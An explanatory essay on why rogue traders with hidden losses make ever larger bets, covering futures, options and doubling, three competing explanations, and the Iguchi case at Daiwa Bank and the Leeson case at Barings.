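# Why traders with hidden losses make ever larger bets

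## How a trading loss comes to be hidden

Rogue trading is unauthorized trading by a market professional, usually with an employer's money. Banks have lost billions of dollars this way. In several of the largest cases, the trader kept a small first loss out of the records that managers saw, then tried to win it back with larger and larger bets. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader in New York, lost $1.1 billion of Daiwa Bank's money. In *Accounting for Greed*, the legal scholar Krawiec (2000) traces the whole sum to a $50,000 loss that Iguchi did not report.

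A trader's reasons for hiding a loss are easier to understand than the reasons for then making larger bets, since each bet risks a far worse discovery. Psychologists and economists have explanations that differ on when the bets should start growing and what would stop the growth.

### Rogue traders and thieves

Krawiec defines a rogue trader as a market professional who buys or sells securities, commodities or derivatives without authority, often for the account in which a bank trades its own money. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Banks usually set each trader a risk limit, which caps how much the trader can stake, and a loss limit, beyond which managers step in. A rogue trader may break one or both. According to Krawiec, Nick Leeson of Barings exceeded his risk limit and then hid the losses, while Iguchi made only low-risk trades in US government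 bonds and evaded his loss limit for nearly eleven years. Evading a loss limit requires a hidden loss, which is a trading loss that the trader keeps out of the records managers see.

Hiding a trading loss differs from ordinary theft. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international rules on bank capital, divides fraud by insiders into two groups. Its *Standardised approach* lists deliberately unreported transactions and deliberately mispriced positions under "unauthorised activity", and embezzlement, forgery and bribes under "theft and fraud". A rogue trader loses the money to whoever took the other side of the trades, rather than keeping it as an embezzler does, and profits only indirectly, by keeping a job and earning a bonus. Krawiec puts the typical bonus at ten to twelve per cent of a trader's net profits, which can be a large sum but is tiny beside the eventual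 losses.

The line between unauthorised trading and honest error is not always clear. FMSB's *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a consultation draft from a standards body for wholesale markets, describes a spectrum from minor mistakes to malicious fraud and notes that the industry has no consistent definitions. A trader can move from mistakes towards fraud without any single decision feeling like the start of it.

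### Futures, margin calls and options

Many of the best-known losses came from futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, though most traders settle in cash instead of delivering or receiving the goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) gives an example in oil. One contract covers 1,000 barrels. At $55 a barrel it is worth $55,000, but the buyer and seller each put down only a deposit of perhaps $2,750, called the initial margin. If the price rises by $5 on each of the next two days, the buyer gains $10,000. The seller, who must deliver at $55 a barrel oil that now costs $65, loses $10,000, more than three and a half times the deposit.

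The seller cannot simply wait for the price to come back. A clearing house stands between the two sides and guarantees payment. At the end of each day it reprices every contract and issues a margin call, a demand for cash, to anyone whose losses have run down their deposit. *Understanding corporate finance*, a manual from the British tax authority HMRC, explains that the clearing house closes the position if the cash does not arrive.

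A trader can therefore hide a futures loss from managers but not from the exchange. Someone at the bank has to send the margin payments, which become harder to explain as the loss grows. Losses on privately negotiated contracts can be easier to hide. Lleo and Ziemba (2014), in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives*, point out that large institutions often traded with one another without daily collateral, so big losses could build up with no margin call to reveal them.

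A hidden loss is a paper loss while the position or account is still open and nobody has settled it. It becomes a realised loss once money changes accounts to settle it. Daily margin payments blur the difference because cash leaves the bank each evening, but the trader still holds the position and can believe that the price will recover.

Options work differently because they bind only the seller. The buyer pays a fee, called the premium, for the right to buy at a fixed price (a call) or sell at one (a put). The seller keeps the premium and must trade at that price if the buyer chooses to. For example, a trader might sell a put on 100 shares at $192 each for a premium of $500. If the shares stay above $192, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller is $500 better off. If they fall to $150, the seller must buy them at $192 each and loses $4,200, before counting the premium. The seller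 of a call can lose any amount, because the share price has no upper limit.

Lleo and Ziemba write that selling options typically brings frequent small profits and an occasional very large loss, with the exposure growing quickly once the market moves the wrong way. It appeals to someone with a hidden loss because the premium arrives on the day of the sale, when there may be margin calls to meet, and the trades may look like steady earnings for weeks or months. But clearing houses require collateral from option sellers too, and more of it as the market turns against the sellers.

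### Error accounts and fictitious trades

Mistakes happen on every trading desk. A clerk buys when the client said to sell, or types an extra zero. Firms put the resulting positions in an error account, which belongs to the firm and which a supervisor should review and clear promptly. According to Open Exam Prep's study guide *Trade Error Handling*, nobody may use the account to store positions or to speculate. But if no supervisor reviews it, a trader can keep a losing position there indefinitely. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) describes how Leeson put his losses in secret accounts.

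A trader can also hide a loss by recording a fictitious trade. Suppose a bank has bought 100 contracts and the trader enters a false sale of 100 contracts. In the bank's records, the real purchase and the false sale cancel out, so managers see little or no risk. But the bank still owns the 100 contracts and gains or loses money on them.

The *Final Notice* (2024) on Travis Klein, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, shows how a trader can begin to hide losses. Klein traded freight and other commodity derivatives at Macquarie Bank in London. In June 2020, after his losses had mounted, his supervisors told him to reduce his risk and take on no more for two weeks. The desk called this being "benched", and supervisors used it to give traders time to rethink. Klein decided that the freight market was too thin for him to sell within days, though he later accepted that he could have sold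 within weeks. Instead, he recorded fictitious trades on the bank's systems to make it look as if he had reduced his risk as instructed. He told the regulator that he felt he could not disappoint his supervisors. Over the next twenty months he recorded 426 such trades, and when the bank found them it lost about $57.8 million unwinding his real positions. This account comes partly from Klein himself, after he was caught, but it fits the instruction he had received.

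### A loss of $20,000

A hypothetical trader buys two oil contracts, covering 2,000 barrels, at $55 a barrel. The price drops to $45, so she has lost $20,000, which is over her limit. She hides the loss by moving the position to an error account that nobody reads. The bank pays the margin call without asking about it, because the sum is small.

The next morning she can report the loss or keep betting. If she reports it, she faces an unpleasant conversation and might lose part of her bonus, but the bank could close the position at a loss of $20,000. FMSB urges firms to encourage such prompt reports, because managers can still deal with the problem while it is small. If she says nothing and merely holds her position, oil must climb back to $55 to recover the loss. If she buys six more contracts at $45, oil only has to rise to $47.50. Enlarging a losing position so that a smaller favourable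 move recovers all earlier losses is called doubling. But a further fall of $5 would then add $40,000 to her losses, instead of $10,000.

Suppose the trader tries to recover her $20,000 loss by betting $20,000 on a coin toss. If she wins, the loss is gone, and if she loses, she is down $40,000 and bets that amount on the next toss. Ten losses in a row, a one in 1,024 chance, would leave her down $20.48 million. Her average loss is still $20,000 ($20.48 million divided by 1,024), but doubling has concentrated all of it in one rare outcome. Real markets are less tidy, every trade costs money, and the bank eventually runs out of money for the next bet.

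Of 1,024 traders who behaved this way, 1,023 would get back to zero and nobody would hear of them. Krawiec similarly cautions that successful rogue traders presumably exist, but only the losing ones become public. The famous cases can therefore show how traders behaved before they were ruined, but not how often hidden losses end in ruin.

Meanwhile, the consequences of confessing get worse. On the second morning, the trader has to admit to a false record as well as a bad trade. Later, confessing would mean losing her job, and after that perhaps going to prison. The penalty then levels off. DuBois (2011) observes in *The catch-22 of catching a rogue trader* that a trader may face much the same penalty for losing $2 billion as for losing $1 billion.

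### Three explanations and what they predict

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The motive is to justify oneself, since closing the position would amount to admitting that opening it was a mistake. In an experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, people gave more money to a failing company division when they had made the original decision to fund it. If this motive drives rogue traders, their bets should grow when the first loss came from their own judgement. They should also stick to the original idea, so that someone who bought oil buys more oil. A trader covering for a clerk's mistake should feel much less pressure to keep betting, at least until he has added bad decisions of his own. The betting should stop when another person takes over the decision, or when the trader no longer has a reputation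 for good judgement to defend.

Loss chasing is taking more risk after a loss in order to win it back. The motive is the pain of the loss, regardless of who caused it. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people measure outcomes from a reference point and become readier to gamble when they are below it. This predicts that a trader's bets will grow from the first loss, when confessing would still do him little harm. The bets should also grow with the total loss, because people are especially drawn to bets that could bring the total back to zero, which is known as the break-even effect. He should be willing to bet in any market that offers a chance to recover the loss. He should stop if he gets back to zero. He should also stop if he accepts that the money is gone, because he then no longer measures outcomes from zero.

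Gambling for resurrection means taking large risks when already ruined, because a win would save the gambler and further losses fall on others. It doesn't require painful feelings or pride. Economists used the idea to explain the conduct of insolvent American savings banks in the 1980s. It depends on limited liability, which caps one's own loss however much others lose. A trader can lose the job and perhaps go to prison, but the employer bears the rest of the loss. Lleo and Ziemba describe traders who raise their exposure exactly when they should cut it, because the job or the bonus may already be lost. If this explanation is right, a $20,000 loss should have little effect on a trader's bets, because the trader still has a career to protect. The bets should jump once further losses would add little to the penalty, and they should be large enough to recover the whole loss, even at poor odds.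 They should stop once the trader has something to lose again. An offer of leniency should also stop them, provided that it is worth more to the trader than the chance of winning everything back.

The explanations overlap. Krawiec counts the dislike of losses among the causes of escalation, and a trader could easily start with one motive and finish with another. The early weeks of a case are the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because a trader who bets heavily while the loss is still small enough to confess is not yet gambling for resurrection. The origin of the loss matters too. Krawiec reports that Leeson's began with a clerk's error, which fits poorly with any account that starts from the need to defend one's own decision. If a trader wins everything back and keeps betting, neither loss chasing nor gambling for resurrection easily explains it. Krawiec offers plainer motives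 that could: the bonus, the status that goes with large profits, and the excitement of the game.

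## Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa Bank, 1984 to 1995

Toshihide Iguchi lost $1.1 billion trading US Treasury bonds. He began in operations at Daiwa Bank's New York branch, where staff record and settle trades. According to Time's *A Blown Billion*, the bank promoted him to trader in 1984 but left him in charge of the books because the office was small. In July 1995, still undetected, he confessed in a letter to the bank's president.

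Most of the evidence about the early years comes from Iguchi himself, in that letter, his guilty plea in October 1995, and a memoir he published while in prison. Because he had falsified the branch's records, investigators could establish how much was missing more easily than how he had lost it.

### The first loss

Iguchi told a federal judge that the scheme began in 1983, when he tried to hide a $50,000 loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995). His memoir puts the loss at $70,000, at a time when he earned $45,000 a year, according to TMJ Partners' *Friday Feature Book Review* (2021). Time estimates it at $200,000. Yamada's *The Daiwa Bank Case*, which summarises an Osaka District Court judgment in a shareholder suit against Daiwa's directors, dates the first illegal trades to June 1984. On any of these figures, the loss was trivial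 for the bank but more than a year's pay for Iguchi.

Iguchi says that he was afraid of losing his job. In *Epilogue to My Billion Dollar Education*, he writes that severe sentences will not stop traders from "rolling the dice one more time" when they would otherwise face the disgrace of dismissal. But Kenji Yasui, a deputy president of Daiwa, told *Time* that Iguchi felt obliged to keep going because the bank had great expectations of him. Both men gave their explanations after the event, and both had reason to prefer a sympathetic story.

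Iguchi also denies that greed played any part and writes that he got nothing from the scheme but agony. This is not quite true, since he also took money for himself. *ビジネスリスク* (橋本, 2003), a Japanese survey of business failures abroad, reports that his sentence included an order to repay $570,000 he had taken. But this is about 0.05% of what he lost, and it cannot explain eleven years of trading.

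### How customers' bonds paid for the losses

Besides trading, Iguchi ran the branch's custody department, which looked after Treasury bonds for Daiwa and its customers. The branch kept these bonds at a larger New York bank, Bankers Trust. In its charges against Daiwa, the Federal Reserve (1995) relied on Iguchi's confession to explain what he did with the bonds.

Suppose he bought bonds for $10 million and had to sell them for $9.9 million. The branch was then $100,000 short, and he could fill the gap by selling $100,000 of someone else's bonds from the custody account. The true balance on Bankers Trust's monthly statement would have exposed the sale, but the statement came to Iguchi first. The Independent reported that he threw the real statements away and forged new ones on official Bankers Trust stationery. The forgeries listed in the American indictment of Daiwa go back to December 1986.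 The indictment put the customers' missing bonds at $377 million, which suggests that around $700 million of the loss came from Daiwa's own holdings.

Iguchi's trading losses were therefore realised, but Daiwa still owed the bonds to their owners. He could still hope to buy replacements before anyone asked for them.

This meant the loss took much less cash to hide than one that brought daily margin calls, as Nick Leeson's did at Barings. The owner of a missing bond expected only interest until the bond matured or the owner wanted to sell it. At an assumed rate of 7 per cent, hiding $100 million of missing bonds would take $7 million a year, while hiding a futures loss of that size would take the full $100 million. Iguchi could get the money for the interest by selling more bonds. According to The Independent, Daiwa acknowledged that in the summer of 1995 it had him do this.

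A direct inquiry to Bankers Trust would have exposed Iguchi at any time. The Osaka court found that the branch's monthly inspectors, internal auditors and outside accountants all failed to make one and relied instead on statements that had passed through the custody department. American examiners noticed that one man was both trading and keeping the records. They criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and November 1993, and its managers assured them that the two jobs had been separated. The Federal Reserve later concluded that Iguchi had kept control of custody and some of the trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’* reports that the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, conceded that examiners had missed some clues.

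Iguchi argues that the size of such losses depends on how lax the employer's controls are, and that he could not have done the same at any other institution. His argument is self-serving, but the regulators agreed that giving one person both jobs was dangerous.

### Whether the bets grew

Time describes Iguchi growing bolder, reportedly trading as much as $500 million of bonds in a day. But he cannot have followed a strict doubling strategy, staking the whole accumulated loss each time, because a first loss of $50,000 would have passed $1.1 billion after fifteen more losses in a row, and Daiwa counted about 30,000 unauthorised trades. The average net loss was roughly $37,000 a trade, less than the smallest figure given for his first loss, although gains and losses on much larger trades could cancel out in that average.

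About half of the $1.1 billion in losses already existed when Yasui became manager of the New York branch, and the Osaka court held him liable only for losses after that. The court found that, as manager, he moved traders to another office to avoid an inspection by New York State. Iguchi told the judge that managers made such moves in 1989 and 1992, and the Osaka court held a different manager responsible for a later one, so Yasui was probably in charge by 1989.

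If so, Iguchi lost the first half in about five years and the second half in about six, or roughly $100 million a year in both periods. But the pace slowed sharply relative to the hidden loss he was trying to recover, which doubled at least eleven times by 1989 and only about once more by 1995.

Some of the later growth in the shortfall required no bets. If $530 million of bonds were missing in 1989 and Iguchi sold more each year to pay 7 per cent interest on them, the shortfall would have grown by about $265 million in six years, nearly half of the later increase. Trading was also expensive. On a $100 million trade, giving up a thirty-second of a percentage point on the price costs $31,250, and 30,000 trades of that size would cost more than $900 million. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has published his individual trades. According to his memoir, as reported in the Los Angeles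 Times' *Jailed Trader Writes Tell-All Book*, he regularly made unauthorised trades of $100 million.

Iguchi's bets most likely grew quickly in the first few years and then stayed at roughly the same size. He did not bet ten times as much after losing $500 million as he had after losing $50 million.

### The confession

Iguchi's letter ran to 30 pages, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cashing out*. In it he described the secret trades, the sale of other people's bonds and the lies to auditors and examiners.

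Daiwa could check the loss Iguchi had confessed to with Bankers Trust. The last forged statement showed $4.6 billion of securities, but Bankers Trust held $3.5 billion, and the $1.1 billion difference matches his confession. This proves that the bonds were gone, but not when he sold them or what he was thinking at the time.

His reasons for confessing are harder to verify. He told the judge that he feared the hidden loss, together with Japan's weak economy, could threaten the bank. Yet *Rogue trader's illicit deals cost Japanese bank pounds 700m*, in The Independent, reports that Daiwa had assets of about £125 billion and wrote off the loss without changing its profit forecast. Time reports that he gave a more practical reason in the letter itself: Daiwa's 1993 changes had made the losses harder to conceal. This is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's finding that he never lost control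 of custody, though the examiners' attention may have made concealment harder even if the new rules did not.

Winn's *Rogue bankers are not criminals, says trader who lost US$1.1b* describes the twelve "nerve-wracking" years Iguchi spent hiding the losses. Iguchi writes in his epilogue that he had responded to difficulties by pushing harder, until he reached breaking point.

Prosecutors alleged that Iguchi's letter confessing the loss to Daiwa also included a proposal to hide it, according to American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*. If they were right, he was asking the bank to help him deceive everyone else.

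### Eight weeks of silence

Akira Fujita, Daiwa's president, had the letter by 24 July 1995. American rules required the bank to report a suspected crime within thirty days, but Daiwa took eight weeks.

Fujita sent a senior manager to New York, who confirmed the loss by 30 July. The Spokesman-Review reported prosecutors' allegation that executives met Iguchi in a Manhattan hotel at about that time and agreed that he should go on selling securities and forging records. On 8 August Fujita told the head of the banking bureau at Japan's Finance Ministry. Yamada writes that the ministry said it was not a good time to disclose the matter, although the Osaka court found too little evidence that the ministry had ordered Daiwa to keep quiet.

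The branch forged a new Bankers Trust statement in mid-August and recorded a false transfer of $600 million of bonds to head office at the end of the month. The Independent reported that prosecutors also accused the branch manager, Masahiro Tsuda, of telling Iguchi to erase the computer disc that held his confession. Daiwa did not tell the Federal Reserve until 18 September, and the public learned of the loss about a week later.

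Daiwa denied any conspiracy. It said it had feared Iguchi would run away or kill himself, and it needed his help to verify the trades. The bank admitted letting him sell securities two or three more times, but only to meet interest payments. Tsuda's lawyer called the delay "a good-faith misunderstanding" in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Daiwa Exec Indicted on Conspiracy*. Daiwa did need to investigate, and the Osaka court accepted that an immediate public announcement would have been dangerous. But the directors could have told American regulators in confidence while they investigated, and needing Iguchi's help does not explain forged statements.

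The silence harmed Daiwa far more than a prompt report would have. Regulators closed its American business, and the bank pleaded guilty to sixteen charges and paid a $340 million fine. A judge sentenced Tsuda to two months in prison and Iguchi to four years. The Japan Times' *Daiwa executives appeal ruling* (2000) reports that in September 2000 the Osaka court ordered eleven current and former executives to pay the bank $775 million. They appealed, and the following year the shareholders settled for 250 million yen, a small fraction of the court's award.

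The executives' conduct shows that people can hide a loss without betting to recover it. They had not made the trades and the bank was solvent, so they had little reason to gamble, and there is no sign that they tried to win the money back. Fujita planned to write off the whole loss in the accounts for the half-year to September. They still hid it, apparently to choose when the bad news came out.

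Daiwa had done something similar before. In *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*, Helfer (1995), who chaired the agency that insures American bank deposits, told the US Senate that a Daiwa subsidiary had lost $97 million on bond trades between 1984 and 1987. Senior managers moved the loss to entities in the Cayman Islands, where Daiwa absorbed it. Helfer mentioned no attempt to win the money back by trading. A bank that can quietly absorb a loss does not need a winning bet to cover it, but Iguchi could not easily have repaid even his first loss from his salary.

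### Which explanation fits

Iguchi began betting when the loss was $200,000 at most, which favours loss chasing over gambling for resurrection as the explanation. But if a bank dismisses a trader for any loss over the limit, he may be as sure to lose his job over $70,000 as over $700,000. He may then see himself as ruined from the first day and think it worthwhile to gamble with the bank's money at once. Iguchi's own account supports gambling for resurrection, since he dwells on dismissal more than on the pain of losing. Yasui's remark is evidence against it, because a bank with great expectations of a young trader might well have forgiven him.

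Escalation of commitment fits the fact that the loss came from Iguchi's own trading. He also kept to Treasury bonds for eleven years, but that is weak evidence of his motives because those were the bonds he had the job of trading and the means of stealing. The theory fits less well after some 30,000 trades, when he no longer had a single decision to defend.

Gambling for resurrection does not easily explain the later years. By about 1989 Iguchi had lost half a billion dollars and had little further punishment to fear, so under this theory his bets should have jumped. Instead the loss seems to have grown at a steady rate for six more years. Loss chasing does not easily explain these years either, since his bets seem not to have kept pace with the loss. Iguchi may have wanted to bet more but couldn't, because very large trades or sales of securities held in custody would have attracted attention.

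When Iguchi confessed, Bankers Trust still held $3.5 billion of securities that he could have sold. A trader who was gambling for resurrection would have had no reason to stop with that much left, unless he thought he was about to be discovered or expected Daiwa to protect him. Loss chasing could explain the confession if he had accepted that the lost money was gone.

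## Nick Leeson at Barings, 1992 to 1995

Nick Leeson hid £827 million of losses at Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762. About two-thirds of the losses came in his last three weeks. His bets are easier to follow than Iguchi's because he traded on public exchanges and two governments investigated him. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995, and inspectors working for Singapore's finance minister reported the same year. In *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek (2001) later used daily market data to examine his strategy.

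The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the British inquiry had been unable to determine Leeson's motives (Hansard, 1995). Leeson had declined to cooperate, and his lawyers called the inquiry's conclusions inaccurate without giving details. He told his own story in *Rogue Trader*, a memoir published in 1996, after he had pleaded guilty to fraud.

### Account 88888

Leeson ran Barings' futures subsidiary in Singapore, which began trading on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX) on 1 July 1992. Like Iguchi, he was in charge of both the trading and the records. At first he only carried out orders for clients and other parts of Barings. Later the bank let him exploit small differences between the Singapore and Osaka prices of futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. He was supposed to buy in the cheaper market and sell the same amount in the more expensive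 one, so that Barings would lose almost nothing if the index moved.

Leeson opened account 88888 on 3 July 1992, nominally as an error account, and used it the same day. Brown and Steenbeek, who draw on the Singapore report, write that around 8 July he gave instructions to change the software so that the account no longer appeared in reports on the firm's trading. He put 2,051 contracts through it that month, and the Singapore inspectors concluded that he could never have meant it only for errors. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, Barings in London still received some figures for the account in a file of margin data, but nobody there analysed them.

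Leeson used the account to speculate and to improve his official results. On 26 January 1995, for example, he sold 16,276 Nikkei contracts from the official arbitrage account to account 88888. The price on the exchange floor was 18,210, but Leeson had his staff record an average of 18,378. Each point was worth ¥500 a contract, so the false price moved ¥1.37 billion of profit into the official account and left an equal loss in the hidden one.

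Leeson also needed the balance on account 88888 to be zero whenever someone might check it. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a court judgment on the auditors, describes how he did this. In September 1992 he arranged a payment from London that arrived on 1 October, and he recorded it as received on 30 September. The judge found that the auditors would have uncovered the account if they had investigated that payment properly. From February 1993 Leeson made false entries at the end of most months and reversed them the next day.

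SIMEX's daily margin calls were a harder problem, which Iguchi never faced. The Singapore report illustrates Leeson's solution with an example that Brown and Steenbeek reprint. A client has sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 has bought 27,000, so SIMEX charges margin on all 57,000. Leeson then records a false sale of 26,000 contracts by account 88888, and the firm reports that it holds only 1,000 bought contracts. SIMEX still has the firm's true net position of 3,000 sold, so it calculates that the firm must have 4,000 sold contracts and charges margin on 5,000 in total.

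Leeson also spent margin money that customers had deposited. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, and he began requesting dollars from Barings' London office, which sent them even though he did not link them to any particular customer.

### From £2 million to £208 million

The British inquiry's figures show how far Leeson's reports departed from his results.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Hidden loss at end of period |
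|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1992 | not given | £2m | £2m |
| 1993 | £8.8m | £21m | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | £185m | £208m |
| January 1995 to the collapse | £18.6m | £619m | £827m |

The hidden loss grew about elevenfold in 1993, ninefold in 1994 and fourfold in the last eight weeks, but not steadily. In a passage of his memoir that Brown and Steenbeek quote, Leeson describes trading harder and harder through the spring of 1993 to win back his losses. When he was £6 million down, he doubled his position again. The market soared in July and put him back in profit. He was so happy that night that he thought he would never go through such tension again. But first thing on Monday morning he had to use account 88888 again, and he writes that "it became an addiction".

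The official figures support part of this story. Brown and Steenbeek write that Leeson always recovered his losses until October 1993. But in *Derivatives Debacles*, Kuprianov (1995) relies on the British report and writes that the hidden loss stayed at £2 million from the end of 1992 until that October. Leeson may have won back £6 million in July without bringing the account to zero.

After October he stopped recovering his losses. He lost £93 million in the first half of 1994 and £92 million in the second, according to *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* (Davis, 1995). He was also selling more and more options, usually as straddles, which combine a call and a put at the same exercise price. The seller of a straddle collects both premiums and makes money if the market stays close to that price, but loses money if it moves far in either direction. In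 November and December 1994 alone, Leeson sold 34,400 options.

The option premiums helped Leeson meet margin calls, and at the end of some months he used them to cancel the deficit on account 88888. So his exposure grew partly because he needed cash and a balance that showed no deficit. He would have needed both even if he had given up hope of winning the money back.

### How doubling works

Brown and Steenbeek call Leeson's strategy doubling. A gambler who starts with a stake of £1 and doubles it after each loss is £1 ahead when he wins, whereas the hypothetical oil trader staked just enough on each coin toss to get back to zero. After three losses, the gambler has lost 1 + 2 + 4 = £7, so he stakes £8 on the fourth toss. A run of n losses costs him 2^n − 1 pounds, and the chance of losing n times in a row is 1 in 2^n.

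| Straight losses | Total lost | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £31 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | £1,023 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 15 | £32,767 | 1 in 32,768 |
| 20 | £1,048,575 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

A gambler who doubles his stake after each loss, and can afford ten losses in a row, will nearly always win his £1, though on average he makes nothing. If he plays one such series every working day, he has about a 78 per cent chance of making a small profit on all 250 days of the year. An employer could easily take this for skill and give him more money to trade with. If the extra money covers five more losses, he is 32 times less likely to be ruined on any given day, but would lose about 32 times as much if he were. Brown and Steenbeek worry that a doubler can grow large enough to endanger other firms before anybody sees him lose.

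Leeson's record looked good because he falsified it. A trader who doubled his bets after each loss and reported his results honestly would also look skilled for a while.

If Leeson had started with a stake of £20,000, doubled it after each loss and never won, he would have lost £328 million after fourteen bets and £655 million after fifteen. Barings had £440 million of shareholders' money. He cannot have doubled his bets so mechanically, since he won many of them and took two and a half years to ruin the bank.

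### From the Kobe earthquake to the collapse

By the start of 1995 Leeson had sold almost 71,000 Nikkei options, and he needed the index to stay between about 19,000 and 20,000. On 11 January a senior SIMEX executive complained that Barings could not explain a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888, according to The Independent.

The Kobe earthquake struck on Tuesday 17 January. The Nikkei index slipped from 19,350 that day to 18,950 on Friday, when Leeson bought 10,814 Nikkei futures. He had held few or none in account 88888 before the earthquake. On Monday 23 January the index dropped 1,000 points, which cost him about ¥5.4 billion, or £35 million, on Friday's purchase alone. The options he had sold were losing money too. Selling futures would have protected him against a further fall, but he kept buying, and by 27 January he held 27,158 March contracts. He also sold thousands of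 Japanese government bond futures, a bet that interest rates would rise.

Meanwhile, the auditors asked about a missing ¥7.8 billion. The prosecutor at his trial said Leeson invented a debt owed by an American customer and forged letters promising payment, The Independent reported.

Leeson could have cut his position in early February. The index had regained more than 1,000 points by 6 February, and Kuprianov puts the hidden loss that day at £253 million, about a fifth more than at New Year. The Reserve Bank of Australia writes that at one point Leeson had recovered all of that year's losses. The Singapore inspectors estimated that stopping him at the end of January would have kept the loss to about a quarter of the final figure.

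Leeson kept buying, and within days the index was falling again. By 22 February he held 60,846 Nikkei contracts, so another fall of 1,000 points would cost about £195 million. He owned nearly half of all outstanding March contracts and could hardly have sold them without driving the price down. Davis reports that he lost £547 million in the last three weeks, including £278 million in five days and £144 million in a single day.

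Unlike Iguchi, Leeson did not choose when to stop. Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, had spent over a week trying to see him about a $190 million gap in the accounts. They met on the evening of 23 February. After a few difficult questions, Leeson said he would be back shortly, but left Singapore that night. Barings could not meet its margin calls, and administrators took control three days later.

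### Brown and Steenbeek's tests

Leeson's purchases after the earthquake look like doubling, but evidence from a few dates could be misleading. Brown and Steenbeek had daily prices and volumes for all the relevant contracts from January 1992 to 1995. The volumes were totals for the whole market and did not identify individual traders, but Brown and Steenbeek reasoned that Leeson traded so much that his trades should show up in them. A trader who doubles trades more heavily after the market moves against him, and has no reason to do so after it moves in his favour.

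Leeson lost money when shares fell or bonds rose. Brown and Steenbeek therefore subtracted the daily return on bond futures from the daily return on Nikkei futures and estimated how SIMEX volume responded the next day. They treated good and bad days separately and compared three periods of about 75 trading days each. The table shows their estimates for Nikkei futures as the change in volume after a 1 per cent move. Figures in brackets are the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

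| Period | After a 1% move against Leeson | After a 1% move in his favour |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 1994 | +4,000 contracts (13%) | −3,700 contracts (11%) |
| November 1994 to the collapse | +4,400 contracts (1.2%) | +3,200 contracts (12%) |
| Collapse to June 1995 | +2,500 contracts (3.3%) | −60 contracts (49%) |

Volume on an ordinary day was 20,000 to 35,000 contracts, so an extra 4,400 is a lot. Brown and Steenbeek think the result for November to February strongly suggests doubling. Those months are the only period in which they find a significant difference between good and bad days.

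But that difference is weaker evidence than it seems. Their test checks whether volume responds to rises and falls in the same direction, so it would also give a positive result if volume went up after any large move, as often happens in a nervous market. To show doubling, they would need to find that volume rose more after bad days than after equally good ones. The gap here is about 1,200 contracts, far smaller than the margin of error. Volume also rose after falls once Leeson had gone, though by less. Brown and Steenbeek think this was probably because other people were selling off his positions in a falling market, which is plausible but hard to check with market totals.

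The same test on bond futures found no sign of doubling in any of the three periods. The researchers suggest that other traders' activity masked Leeson's. But account 88888 made up 24 per cent of SIMEX's bond futures volume by November 1994, so if he was doubling there, the test should have shown some sign of it. He may have doubled only in shares. A further test on Nikkei options gave weak support.

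They also checked whether Leeson's buying pushed up prices in Singapore, as he believed it did. From the earthquake until he fled, Nikkei futures cost on average 0.7 points more in Singapore than in Osaka, on an index of about 18,000. The gap is statistically significant but tiny, and about two-thirds of it remained in the months after ING, a Dutch bank, bought Barings. Leeson could still have pushed up prices in both cities, since other traders would quickly have closed any gap between them.

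The most direct evidence comes from Leeson's positions, which the Singapore inspectors published for the final month. Brown and Steenbeek added up his gains and losses from 26 January 1995 and compared them with his net position in Nikkei and bond futures. The position grew as the losses grew, and the relationship is significant at the 1 per cent level. His only sales were modest and came when he was ahead.

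This evidence covers only about twenty trading days, all from the period when he was ruining the bank, and cannot show how he traded in 1992 or 1993. His buying could also have caused the larger losses, rather than the reverse, because a trader who keeps buying in a falling market loses more by holding more. The timing of his sales is more convincing, but a trader who wanted to prop up the index to protect his options would also have bought as it fell. *Not Just One Man* concludes that nobody knows whether Leeson made his first large purchase for that reason or because he thought the market had overreacted to the earthquake.

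### A colleague's mistake or a star's reputation

Leeson traces the hidden account to someone else's mistake. According to Caproasia (2015), a colleague sold 20 contracts that a customer had wanted to buy, at a cost of £20,000. The Singapore inspectors' dates make this hard to accept as the whole explanation, though they do not disprove it. Leeson ordered the account hidden within about a week of the firm's first trade, so either the mistake came almost immediately or he had a hidden account ready before he needed one. The 20 contracts were also only 1 per cent of what passed through the account that July.

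Leeson may not have planned a long fraud. In Treasury Today, he recalls that he didn't expect his first deception to stay hidden for more than two days, and that he became more confident when nobody found it.

Brown and Steenbeek write that in 1993 Leeson's unauthorised positions served mainly to create profits in the official accounts, which made him a star on SIMEX and raised his standing at Barings. According to Kuprianov, Leeson received a bonus of £130,000 for 1993 and was due £450,000 for 1994.

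Leeson's reputation as a star trader would also explain why he carried on the Monday after he recovered his losses in July 1993. If he had only wanted the money back, he should have stopped, or at least rested. But he had to report more profits, and he produced them by making account 88888 overpay for its trades. Each false profit therefore created a new hidden loss, which he then had to win back.

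If every pound of Leeson's reported profit came out of account 88888, those transfers would make up 42 per cent of the loss in 1993, 15 per cent in 1994 and 3 per cent in 1995. His reputation may have kept the account open, but nearly all of the final loss came from bets on the market.

Loss chasing describes Leeson's bets better than escalation of commitment does. He writes in his memoir that he was determined to win back his losses. He tried several markets, and in the last month he bought more as he lost more. Escalation of commitment fits the way he stuck with the Nikkei as it fell, but it does not fit his bets on bonds and short-term interest rates, and the first loss may have been a colleague's mistake.

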